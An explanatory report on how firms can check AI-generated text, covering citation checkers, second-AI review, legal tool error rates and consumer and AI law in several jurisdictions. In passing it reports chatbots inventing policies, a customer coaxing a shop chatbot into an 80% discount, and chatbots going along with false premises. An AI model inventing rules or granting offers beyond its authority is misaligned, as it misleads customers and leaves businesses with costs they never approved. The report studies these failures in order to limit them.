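A reviewer who only read the text through would probably have missed most of the errors in the documented cases. One who looked up each hot spring, novel or court decision would have caught nearly all the invented ones, even without special expertise. To catch the false quotation from the hammock expert, a reviewer would have had to phone the expert, and to catch the car dealer's mistaken offer, they would have had to know how to value a used BMW.

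### Automatic citation checks

Software can do some of the citation checking. CourtListener's free lookup page handles one citation at a time, while its developer version can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin, who keeps the database of fake-citation cases, also offers a checker called Pelaikan, which was free for three documents a month in June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

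Someone still has to read each case to see whether it supports the lawyer's point. A lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases, to find out whether a later court has overturned the decision. The established citators require paid subscriptions. None of these tools will detect a weak argument built on real cases, and only a lawyer who knows the client's situation is likely to notice it.

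A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake, either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI systems on excerpts from real briefs, including 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5, which searched elsewhere before deciding, wrongly flagged 25%. People who represent themselves have the hardest time resolving these doubts because they rarely have access to a commercial database.

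Some newer tools also try to check whether a cited source supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that checks this and whether each case is real, in about eight minutes per document. The team tried it on 26 court filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement doesn't give an error rate.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how well language models do this second task. Verma changed either the case or only the page number in real citations, then gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or decision. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught just 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on roughly the right topic. Lawyers who reviewed a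 sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the supposed errors may have been acceptable citations.

Even so, such a model could save time. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 83% of the citations to wrong pages and 12% of the good citations. In a brief with 20 citations, one of them to the wrong page, it would flag about three on average. A lawyer could read those first, but one who read only those would still have a 17% chance of missing the bad citation.

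### Can a second AI system check the first?

A second AI system costs little and doesn't get bored. If a person misses 20% of errors and an AI checker misses 40%, only 8% should get past both (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this calculation to argue that even a mediocre AI checker can be worth adding. But the calculation holds only if the two miss errors independently. If the AI checker finds only errors that the person would have found anyway, 20% still get through.

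AI systems miss many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By a standard formula, ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A firm that drafts with one company's model should therefore probably check with another's. Changing the type of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built specially to make judgements and found that they went wrong in the same places.

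Different AI systems often catch different errors, though. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information, and human reviewers also find omissions hard to spot. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a firm that uses several checkers has to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

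Letting a checker look up sources may help more than adding another opinion. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 58% of the planted citation errors when it had only the text, and 84% when it could search legal databases and the web. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Code, a programming assistant that can also use search tools, found only 63% of the errors, but about 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. GPT-5 with search would suit a lawyer who has an hour to dismiss false alarms, while Claude Code would save time but miss more errors.

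These tests used older models, so current ones may do better. But a better checker could still bring back automation bias if a reviewer sees that it has approved the document and stops reading.

### How often do legal research tools get it wrong?

Lawyers could also start with a tool that makes fewer mistakes. The most quoted figure comes from a 2024 evaluation, which found that research tools made for lawyers hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure is of little use for judging the tools lawyers can buy now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the evaluation predates both LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which came out in 2025.

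Newer results are mixed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 American legal research questions to three specialist tools and ChatGPT in July 2025. The specialist tools answered accurately 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT 80%, but the specialist tools cited better sources. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, which also took into account the quality of the sources and the writing, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part.

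Both did poorly on a harder test. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have got 50%. A research tool that some of the researchers had developed scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they found that, in many of its apparent errors, it had correctly identified provisions missed by the government lawyers who compiled the answers. They rechecked only their own tool's answers, so the commercial tools may also have deserved somewhat higher scores.

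General chatbots haven't improved steadily at citing cases. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were wrong with the earliest models and 1.2% with the best version from mid-2024, but the share rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors occur independently, a document with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong citation at the 1.2% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

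All of these rates are high enough that the answers need checking, but some people treat a specialist tool's answer as final. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Checking a sample or only the risky claims

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample. If one item in 20 contains an error and the reviewer catches every error, checking 10 items gives about a 40% chance of finding one, and checking 20 gives a 64% chance. To reach 95%, the firm would need to check 59. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, like Biro's doctors, the chance of finding one in a sample of 20 falls to 26%. So it is better to check a few items properly, looking up every fact, than to skim many.

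A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 14% of all items were bad, about 5% of 20-item samples would contain no errors. The owner should start a new sample after changing the AI tool, the prompt or the supplier, because the old results may no longer apply.

If a company publishes 1,000 posts a year and checks 20 at random, a post that recommends a dangerous trail to hikers has a 2% chance of being checked. Sampling therefore suits work in which each error does little damage and the owner can fix the cause, for example by rewriting the prompt or dropping a supplier. It is a poor choice for safety advice or court filings.

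For those, sorting claims by the damage they could do makes more sense. The tour company could ignore a dull description of a sunset but confirm every price, opening time and safety claim. A newspaper could do the same for every quotation and accusation. This saves time only if someone can recognise the risky claims. A list of categories works better for that than a reviewer's suspicions, because false sentences look like true ones.

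AI systems can help with the sorting by flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, but some do this better than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second gave better signals about which answers to review. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that the second needed about a quarter less review.

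### Limiting what a chatbot can say

A business can also restrict a chatbot so that fewer of its answers need checking. The mildest restriction is to have it answer from the company's written policy. Businesses usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer based on them.

The model can still add claims that aren't in the documents. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight such systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The best one overall, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on data protection law and 8% of its answers on the civil code. The worst, which used a small open model, did so in nearly half of its answers on data protection law.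 A shop's two-page returns policy is much simpler than a civil code, so a shop's chatbot would probably make fewer errors.

Questions based on a false assumption caused particular trouble. A customer might ask, "How do I claim the bereavement discount after my trip?", when the airline doesn't allow claims after travel. A chatbot designed to be helpful may explain how to apply instead of correcting the customer. The owner can test for this before launch by writing ten such questions from the company's policies, which might take an hour.

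A stricter design lets the chatbot choose a passage but not reword it, so customers see the company's own text on refunds, prices and account rules. The chatbot can still pick the wrong passage, but it can't invent a rule, as Cursor's did with its limit of one device per customer. The owner only has to check each passage once, and again when the policy changes.

Discounts need a limit outside the language model. An instruction such as "never offer more than 10%" is more text for the model to interpret, and a persistent customer may get the model to exceed the limit. The British shop's ordering system rejected the invented code, but the shop also needed a check on outgoing messages. Simple software can hold any reply that contains a percentage, a currency sign or the word "refund" until a person approves it, and tell the customer that someone will answer in the morning. It will also hold some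 harmless replies, and it will miss an offer of "half price" unless someone has included those words.

### Matching the check to the work

The times in the table are rough estimates for a person who already knows where to look. They cover checking for errors but not fixing them.

| Work | Cheapest useful check | Rough time | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and tour pages | Look up every place; confirm prices, times and safety claims; compare pictures with what the organiser has ordered | 1 minute per place, 5 minutes if the details matter | Deliberate exaggeration |
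| Articles and bought-in supplements | Look up every book and person; trace quotations to their source | 2 minutes per name or title, 10 per quotation | Omissions and mistakes in the source |
| Court filings | Look up every citation, then read the cited pages | 20 minutes for 20 lookups, about 2 hours with reading | Overturned decisions, unless the lawyer also uses a citator |
| Customer-service chatbots | Use fixed text for policies; hold promises of money; read transcripts | A day to set up, then 1 minute per conversation | Wrong passages that customers act on before anyone reads the transcript |

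The weekly check imagined earlier for Tasmania Tours would take about 20 minutes if the reviewer spent one minute on each place instead of five. A minute would probably have been enough to catch Weldborough Hot Springs. But the reviewer would have needed a map or a local phone number, because a web search might have returned another AI-written article recommending the same springs.

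## Can customers and consumer authorities make a small firm pay?

A tour company that expects no consequences from a mistake may skip even a one-minute check. Laws against misleading customers give it a reason to check. They usually apply to sole traders as well as airlines, and they make no exception for claims written by software. But they change a firm's behaviour only if someone is likely to enforce them and the firm will still have money to pay.

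### Britain's ban on misleading customers

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has covered unfair treatment of consumers since 6 April 2025. It bans 32 practices outright, including fake reviews. It also prohibits giving false or misleading information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national regulator, explains this test in *Unfair commercial practices*. Visiting a shop or clicking through a website counts as a decision, as does making a purchase. The CMA doesn't have to find a customer who believed the claim. If a firm states a fact about its product and can't produce evidence for it, the CMA or a court may treat the statement as false.

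Pictures of a hall full of Christmas trees would probably fail this test if they brought families to the nearly bare warehouse in Redruth. The rules also cover marketing professionals who promote somebody else's product, so a hotel and the agency that writes its blog could both be responsible for the same post. The stallholders at the Redruth market have less protection, because the Act protects consumers and they booked as businesses. They would have to rely on their contracts or on separate regulations about misleading marketing between businesses.

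An article like the one about Weldborough Hot Springs would be a harder case if a British company published it, because nobody was selling the place that readers drove to. An enforcer would have to show that the article promoted the company's tours and was likely to affect a decision about a product. The enforcer could argue this, because such posts exist to bring people to a booking page. But this part of the Act would not help the hotel owner who answered the phone calls, because she was not a consumer.

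The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it indicates what the regulator expects.

The CMA asks for "a human in the loop". In its examples, someone with suitable experience regularly checks marketing campaigns, refund decisions and customer conversations, then corrects the AI agent's instructions if something is wrong. Much of this checking would happen after customers had seen the output, so a firm could follow the examples fairly closely without anyone approving a post before it went live.

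### Who enforces the British rules?

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to enforce consumer law directly and impose fines of up to 10% of a group's global turnover, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Unfair trading with consumers* (2025). A small firm's maximum fine can exceed 10%, because the Act sets the limit at £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. A tour company that takes £200,000 a year could in theory face a fine larger than its annual income.

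A small tour company is more likely to hear from one of two other bodies. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, can tell a firm to withdraw or change a misleading advertisement, including one on the firm's own website, but it can't impose a fine or order a refund. Such an instruction may be enough for an owner who didn't know about the mistake and wants to correct it, though it does little about an organiser who has already sold the tickets.

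Trading Standards services, which belong to local councils, can investigate firms, issue warnings and take firms to court. The consumer organisation Which? sent freedom of information requests to all 187 services in England, Scotland and Wales. Its report, *Trading Standards resources and activities* (2025), puts their combined staff in 2024 at the equivalent of 2,284 full-time workers, including administrators and apprentices. The services enforce about 300 pieces of legislation, on subjects from petrol pumps to animal welfare.

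The London borough of Enfield had 1.4 staff for 14,910 businesses. If they each worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing but read business websites, at half an hour per site, they would need more than three years to read them all, and they would also have to be able to recognise false claims.

Services reported more than 50,000 complaints, 116 criminal prosecutions and just over 500 formal warnings in 2023–24 under fair trading, the category closest to misleading advertising. That is about one prosecution for every 430 complaints. If each prosecution led to a £10,000 fine, fines would average £23 per complaint, which would pay for very little checking.

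This is a crude measure of the risk. Many complaints are minor, several may concern the same firm, and a prosecution can take longer than a year. Some services also prefer advising businesses to prosecuting them. The risk is therefore higher than the average suggests for a firm with 40 angry customers, and lower for an honest firm with one wrong opening time. Still, of the 125 services that answered a question about staffing, 64% said a shortage of staff hours had at least sometimes stopped them from investigating complaints.

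Only 16 services told Which? that they prioritised fair trading, compared with 94 that prioritised illegal alcohol and tobacco, including vapes. That may be sensible for a team of three, since an unsafe vape can do more harm than an inaccurate blog post. But 45 services had also cut back on proactive work such as routine inspections over the previous five years, so they are unlikely to find a false page unless someone complains.

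In Scotland, where the Glasgow chocolate event took place, Trading Standards officers can't bring prosecutions themselves and have to send their evidence to the national prosecution service. CTSI's *Staffing Crisis for Local Authority Trading Standards in Scotland* (2025) reports that staff numbers had fallen below 250 for the first time, and that 60% of staff were over 50.

In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), John Herriman, who runs the Chartered Trading Standards Institute (CTSI), told MPs that council funding for trading standards had fallen by about 39% over 10 to 15 years. Rocio Concha of Which? thought it impossible to enforce 300 laws with present resources. Both organisations campaign for stronger enforcement, so their alarm is predictable, but the staffing figures support them. Kyle (2026), in *Letter from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade*,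 told the committee about a government review of the consumer protection system.

### Alberta's free coffees

In Canada, the Government of Alberta's *Business use of artificial intelligence* advises small firms that an error by an AI agent that deals with customers counts the same as an error by a salesperson. This applies only to tools that the business uses or sends customers to. A shop has to honour a 50% discount offered by its own email assistant, but not a half-price sale that ChatGPT invents when somebody asks it about the shop.

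Two of the examples concern an invented coffee shop. In one, the shop's AI agent gives a customer a code for 10% off. Refusing the code may be an unfair practice if the customer can show that it came from the shop's website. In the other, the agent tells a customer, "Your next 100 coffees are free". The shop can refuse because this is obviously a mistake, but the province expects the shop to show that it has taken steps to prevent similar errors. Repeated errors could be unfair practices.

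The shop therefore gets some leniency over a first absurd offer, provided it acts on the cause. The claim in *Moffatt* was different because the passenger had to prove carelessness and a loss. It is less clear how Alberta would treat the British customer who spent an hour coaxing a chatbot into an 80% discount. That offer was bigger than the one in the email example but less absurd than 100 free coffees, and the province gives no example of a customer who manipulates the system.

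In another example, a gym's AI-written advertisement offers membership for $10 a month with access to a sauna. Members also have to pay a $5 monthly administration fee, and the Edmonton branch has no sauna, although the Calgary one does. Both the price and the sauna claim would be unfair practices. Anyone who worked at the Edmonton branch could have caught them in a few seconds.

The province advises businesses to have an employee, a lawyer or someone else outside the firm review advertising, contracts and other documents that AI creates. This is closer to human review than the CMA's examples, because a business would naturally review a contract before a customer signs it. But the review is only advised, and a gym is at fault only if its prices mislead people, whether or not a manager reviewed them.

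### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

The American equivalent is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves, but many states have similar laws that let customers sue.

The FTC used section 5 against DoNotPay, which advertised an online subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had its principal office in London and sold to customers in the United States. DoNotPay was a provider, but the same law covers a shop that uses somebody else's chatbot.

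According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a standard subscription cost $36 every two months. DoNotPay advertised help with matters including defamation letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and small-claims lawsuits. A separate plan for small businesses cost $49.99 a month. One feature was supposed to check a firm's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it could not do so.

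The legal documents could contain very little detail. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions or concerns, but gave everyone the same irrelevant reply about updating their profile. The resulting half-page letter contained that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

DoNotPay's software connected to ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that none of the company's technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American law, and that the company hadn't tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleged that employees hadn't tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of these features, and that the company hadn't employed or hired lawyers to do so.

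DoNotPay could have afforded some testing. It claimed to cover 200 areas of law, and a lawyer charging $250 an hour could have spent an hour on each for $50,000. That is far too little time to establish that a feature is reliable, but enough to notice a chatbot that answers every question with a message about profile settings.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* required the company to pay $193,000, about what 900 standard subscribers would have paid in a year, and to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case.

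DoNotPay may no longer claim that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence must come from tests or other research by qualified people, using methods that the profession accepts. For ten years, DoNotPay must create records of complaints, advertisements and its compliance with the order. It must also keep any test results that contradict its advertising. FTC staff may pose as customers to monitor it. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes back to court over a violation.

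These terms are demanding, but they mostly concern what the company tells customers. The order doesn't require a lawyer to read a letter before a subscriber sends it. DoNotPay could comply by dropping its claims about the robot lawyer and selling the same letters as simple templates. Customers would then know better what they were buying, but nobody would have reviewed the letters.

Enforcement was also slow. California's State Bar began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021, more than three years before the final order. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the Bar that the company would stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the FTC found the phrase still in use on the company's app-store pages in November 2023.

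### Recovering a £35 ticket

The FTC can send refunds to customers who would otherwise have to pursue the money individually. In 2024 it used companies' customer records to send refunds in 26 cases, and 59% of the eligible people had cashed theirs when the FTC counted. The FTC (2025) reports that its actions led to more than $339 million in refunds that year.

A parent who paid £35 for a ticket to Willy's Chocolate Experience would start by asking the organiser for a refund, which costs nothing. Eighteen days after the event, only some families had received their promised refunds. The Independent's *Willy Wonka experience organisers ‘truly sorry for the mess’* describes a mother with terminal cancer who was still waiting for £56. The company suggested that people who hadn't received a refund check with their bank.

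If an event or tour firm refuses to pay, its British customers often have no ombudsman to turn to. Anne Pardoe of the charity Citizens Advice told the Business and Trade Committee that firms in such trades often answer a complaint with "Yeah, not interested", and the matter ends there. Customers do still have legal rights. According to MyLawyer's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, people misled after April 2025 can use the remedies in the earlier regulations until the new Act's own remedies take effect.

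They may have to go to court to use them. Small-claims procedures are for people without lawyers and handle disputes of up to £10,000 in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland. Scottish courts have recently charged around £20 to start a claim as small as this one. Suppose the parent also spends three hours on the forms and the hearing, and values that time at £15 an hour, for a total cost of £65. If the company loses and pays back the ticket and the fee, the parent receives £55 and is still £10 worse off than if they had not sued.

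A family with four tickets would get £160 under the same assumptions. Suing is worthwhile for them if their chance of receiving the money is better than about 41%. They could win the case and still not receive it, because the court doesn't collect the money. If the company ignores the judgment, the family has to start enforcement, which takes more time and usually another fee.

Suppose the organiser sold 850 tickets at £35 and refused all refunds. It would owe nearly £30,000, but if only one buyer in ten sued and won, it would pay about £3,000 plus court fees. A small-claims court would normally just order the payment, without telling the organiser to have somebody compare the pictures with the warehouse next time.

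### When there is no money left

A judgment is worth only what the customer can collect, which is the practical side of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. That amount depends partly on the legal form of the business. A sole trader owes the firm's debts personally, so a creditor can pursue their savings and other property. A limited company owes its own debts, and the owner normally loses no more than they put in. Two tour guides with identical websites and incomes can therefore have very different amounts at stake.

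If a company becomes insolvent, its customers are generally treated as unsecured creditors, who are paid only after the costs of winding it up and lenders with security over its assets. If it has been dissolved, a customer can't sue it without first having it restored to the register. That can cost several hundred pounds, so it isn't worth doing to recover the price of a £35 ticket. Trading Standards Wales warns customers that they may lose their money in either situation.

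Some recent British cases show how little customers can recover from a small firm. They concern solar panels, hospitality packages and kitchens, not AI text, but a customer misled by a chatbot would face the same difficulty with the same sort of company. The Insolvency Service's *Solar panel firm shut down after preying on pensioners* describes complaints and court judgments of more than £400,000. Nine people got back a total of £7,010, less than 2p in the pound, and some of those who got nothing may have won in court.

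Darcella, which sold packages for sports and music events, promised refunds for bookings it cancelled but never paid them, according to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate sports and music hospitality provider shut down*. Shutting down such a company protects future customers but doesn't provide money to refund past ones.

An owner can also close one company and start another. kbbreview's *Manchester KBB retailer ordered to close over phoenix fraud* reports that 21 customers said they had paid more than £50,000 to two kitchen companies that shared a director. Investigators believed a third company was meant to continue the scheme.

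Directors of a failed company don't automatically have to pay its customers. In Britain, they can become personally liable if they commit fraud themselves, guarantee a debt, or keep trading when they should know the company can't avoid insolvency. Reusing a liquidated company's name can also make them liable for the new company's debts. Somebody has to prove one of these grounds for liability, and a liquidator with no money may not try.

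Directors can also commit an offence under consumer law if they agree to their company's illegal practice, or if it happens because of their neglect. A prosecutor could plausibly target a director who knew that the AI tool invented attractions and told staff to publish its articles unread, but not one who reasonably relied on an experienced editor. A prosecution might punish the director without getting anybody's £35 back, although the court can also order compensation.

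### Leaving the choice of safeguard to the firm

There is still a good case for relying on consumer law. An authority can act against a misleading AI-written page without waiting for a new law, and firms can choose whatever safeguard costs them least. For example, the coffee shop can stop its chatbot from mentioning discounts, the gym can paste in its own price list, and a tour company can phone a pub in each village it recommends.

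A law requiring a person to read every item would take away that choice. Firms would have to pay for review even where mistakes are rare and cheap to fix, and some would comply by having an employee click "approve" without reading the item. Consumer law does not penalize a firm for publishing 500 accurate posts without checking any of them.

This argument depends on firms expecting to pay for most of the harm they do. A hotel with a building, regular guests and a local reputation may well expect that. A company that rents a warehouse for one weekend probably doesn't, especially if each customer has lost only £35 and the local Trading Standards team has two people. A bigger maximum fine wouldn't change that, but more officers, or an authority that collects refunds for all customers at once, would make a firm with some money more likely to pay.

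Authorities can also encourage checking without requiring it, by giving firms credit for it when something goes wrong. In Britain, a firm charged with a crime over an unfair practice can generally defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Alberta expects something similar from the coffee shop after its absurd offer. The owner could give a decent answer by showing a list of the questions they tried on the chatbot before launch and a note of what they changed after it gave away 100 coffees.

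## Do AI laws apply to small deployers?

Consumer law gives the coffee shop a reason to test its chatbot but doesn't specify how. An AI law could specify who has to check what, and when. Several AI laws were in force or about to apply by December 2026, and most cover small firms. But they rarely require anyone to review an advert, an article, a court filing or a chatbot's answer before it is published, filed or sent.

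### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Its human-oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A firm using a high-risk system would therefore break the rule if its review were only nominal, with an untrained assistant clicking "approve" all day.

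The high-risk duties don't apply to most of what small operators make with AI. A tour company with four staff would have these duties if it used AI to rank applicants for a guide's job, but not if it used AI to write about beaches, even though falsely saying a beach has a lifeguard could do more harm than a bad shortlist. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer write a brief. A shop's chatbot is normally off the list too, unless it does something like assess a customer's credit.

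The oversight duties haven't started yet, either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems on the list, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they start in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

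The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It didn't extend the oversight duties to blogs or newspapers. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but guidelines can only interpret the law's list of high-risk systems.

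### Article 50: a label or a reviewer

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, covers far more of this work. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, even though other parts of the Act were delayed. Providers have to design chatbots so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This disclosure would have told the BMW owner in Toronto that "Quinn" was not a salesperson, but it wouldn't have corrected Quinn's offer.

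Under Article 50(4), deployers must label deepfakes. The Act's definition includes realistic AI pictures of existing places or events that people would take for real. A lifelike picture of a Christmas market in a real hall might qualify. If so, the organiser would have to label it even if someone had checked it against the hall, because human review doesn't remove the duty for pictures.

The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. There are two exceptions. One concerns criminal investigations. The other covers text that has gone through "human review or editorial control", provided that a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A report on a council meeting clearly concerns the public interest and a post about five quiet beaches probably doesn't, but a summer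 reading list is harder to classify.

The exception gives a publisher a reason to review AI text if a label would cost it something. Suppose a label on an AI-drafted council report would put off enough readers to cost a local newspaper €5. A proper check costs €7 in staff time and saves €3 on average in corrections and complaints. Without Article 50(4), the paper would skip the check, because it costs €4 more than it saves. Under the rule, a checked report needs no label, so checking leaves the paper €1 better off than publishing an unchecked report with a label.

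An editor who clicks "approve" without reading the report also avoids the label, at almost no cost, which leaves the paper €5 better off. The paper would choose the real check only if it expected nominal review to bring fines of more than €4 per article. The exception requires "a process", but the Act doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to look anything up. An authority could argue that clicking a button isn't review. A log showing that one editor approved 40 articles in ten minutes would support that argument, but someone would have to request the log first.

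If readers don't mind labels, the newspaper can label every AI article and check none of them, because Article 50 doesn't require a labelled article to be true.

The labelling duty falls on the deployer, which also leaves a gap for bought-in material. If the Heat Index supplement had appeared in Europe, the deployer would probably have been the freelancer who used ChatGPT. The newspapers had only bought finished text, so they might not have had to label it, even if the reading list counted as a matter of public interest. The same question would arise for a hotel that buys its blog posts from an agency.

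### Lower fines for smaller firms

A large company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, the maximum is the lower of the two. A tour company with a turnover of €200,000 a year could therefore be fined at most €6,000. Britain's consumer law applies the higher of its two limits even to small firms.

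The lower maximum fine is probably enough to get articles labelled, since adding a label takes seconds. It does less to deter nominal review. If the newspaper in the example publishes 500 AI-drafted council reports a year, fines would have to average more than €2,000 a year to make real checks worthwhile. Its maximum fine is €12,000 on a turnover of €400,000, so an authority would have to catch it and impose the maximum more than once every six years.

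### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to pass national laws to put it into effect. A chatbot on the market by then stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

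The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, such as the price of a ticket wasted because of a deployer's AI text. It compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Claims must also concern a product, and the directive states that information isn't one. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, including AI providers but not ordinary users of their tools.

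A deployer can still become a manufacturer by putting its own name on a chatbot or building one for its own use. If *Moffatt* had happened in Europe under the new rules, the airline might have counted as the manufacturer of its chatbot. But Moffatt would have had no claim under the directive, because the loss was purely financial.

An injury doesn't guarantee a claim either. If a hiker breaks a leg after reading an AI-written blog post that calls a dangerous trail easy, the directive doesn't apply because the post is information. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

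Liability is less clear if the hiker gets the same advice from the tour company's own chatbot. The hiker could argue that the software was defective because it gave dangerous answers, and the company could reply that those answers are only information. No example in the directive settles this. If the hiker is right, the hiker could also have a claim against the company that supplied the underlying AI system, which is more likely to have the money to pay. The directive bars member states from capping liability and lets them set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable firm is insolvent.

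People with purely financial losses can still bring any claims they have under contract law, consumer law or national negligence rules. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no size threshold. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would have barred Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt*, which the tribunal called remarkable.

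But Air Canada made that argument and lost anyway. The bar is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, and the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. For a negligence claim, they must show a lack of ordinary care. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. An owner who already knew that the AI tool was sometimes completely wrong, as the owner of Tasmania Tours did, would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

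AB 316 doesn't require review, but it stops a business from blaming the software, which makes a record of what the business checked more useful. The law doesn't help a plaintiff when the defendant has no money. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, supporters included the state's federation of labor unions, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it.

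### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original covered AI used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, health care, education and housing. It would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from both duties if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. It would still have had to notify the people affected and let them appeal against some decisions.

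Critics objected to the Colorado AI Act's breadth, uncertainty and possible burden on local businesses, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law does not include a duty of care or require risk-management programmes or impact assessments, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. It therefore frees large firms from the main duties that small firms were already exempt from. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

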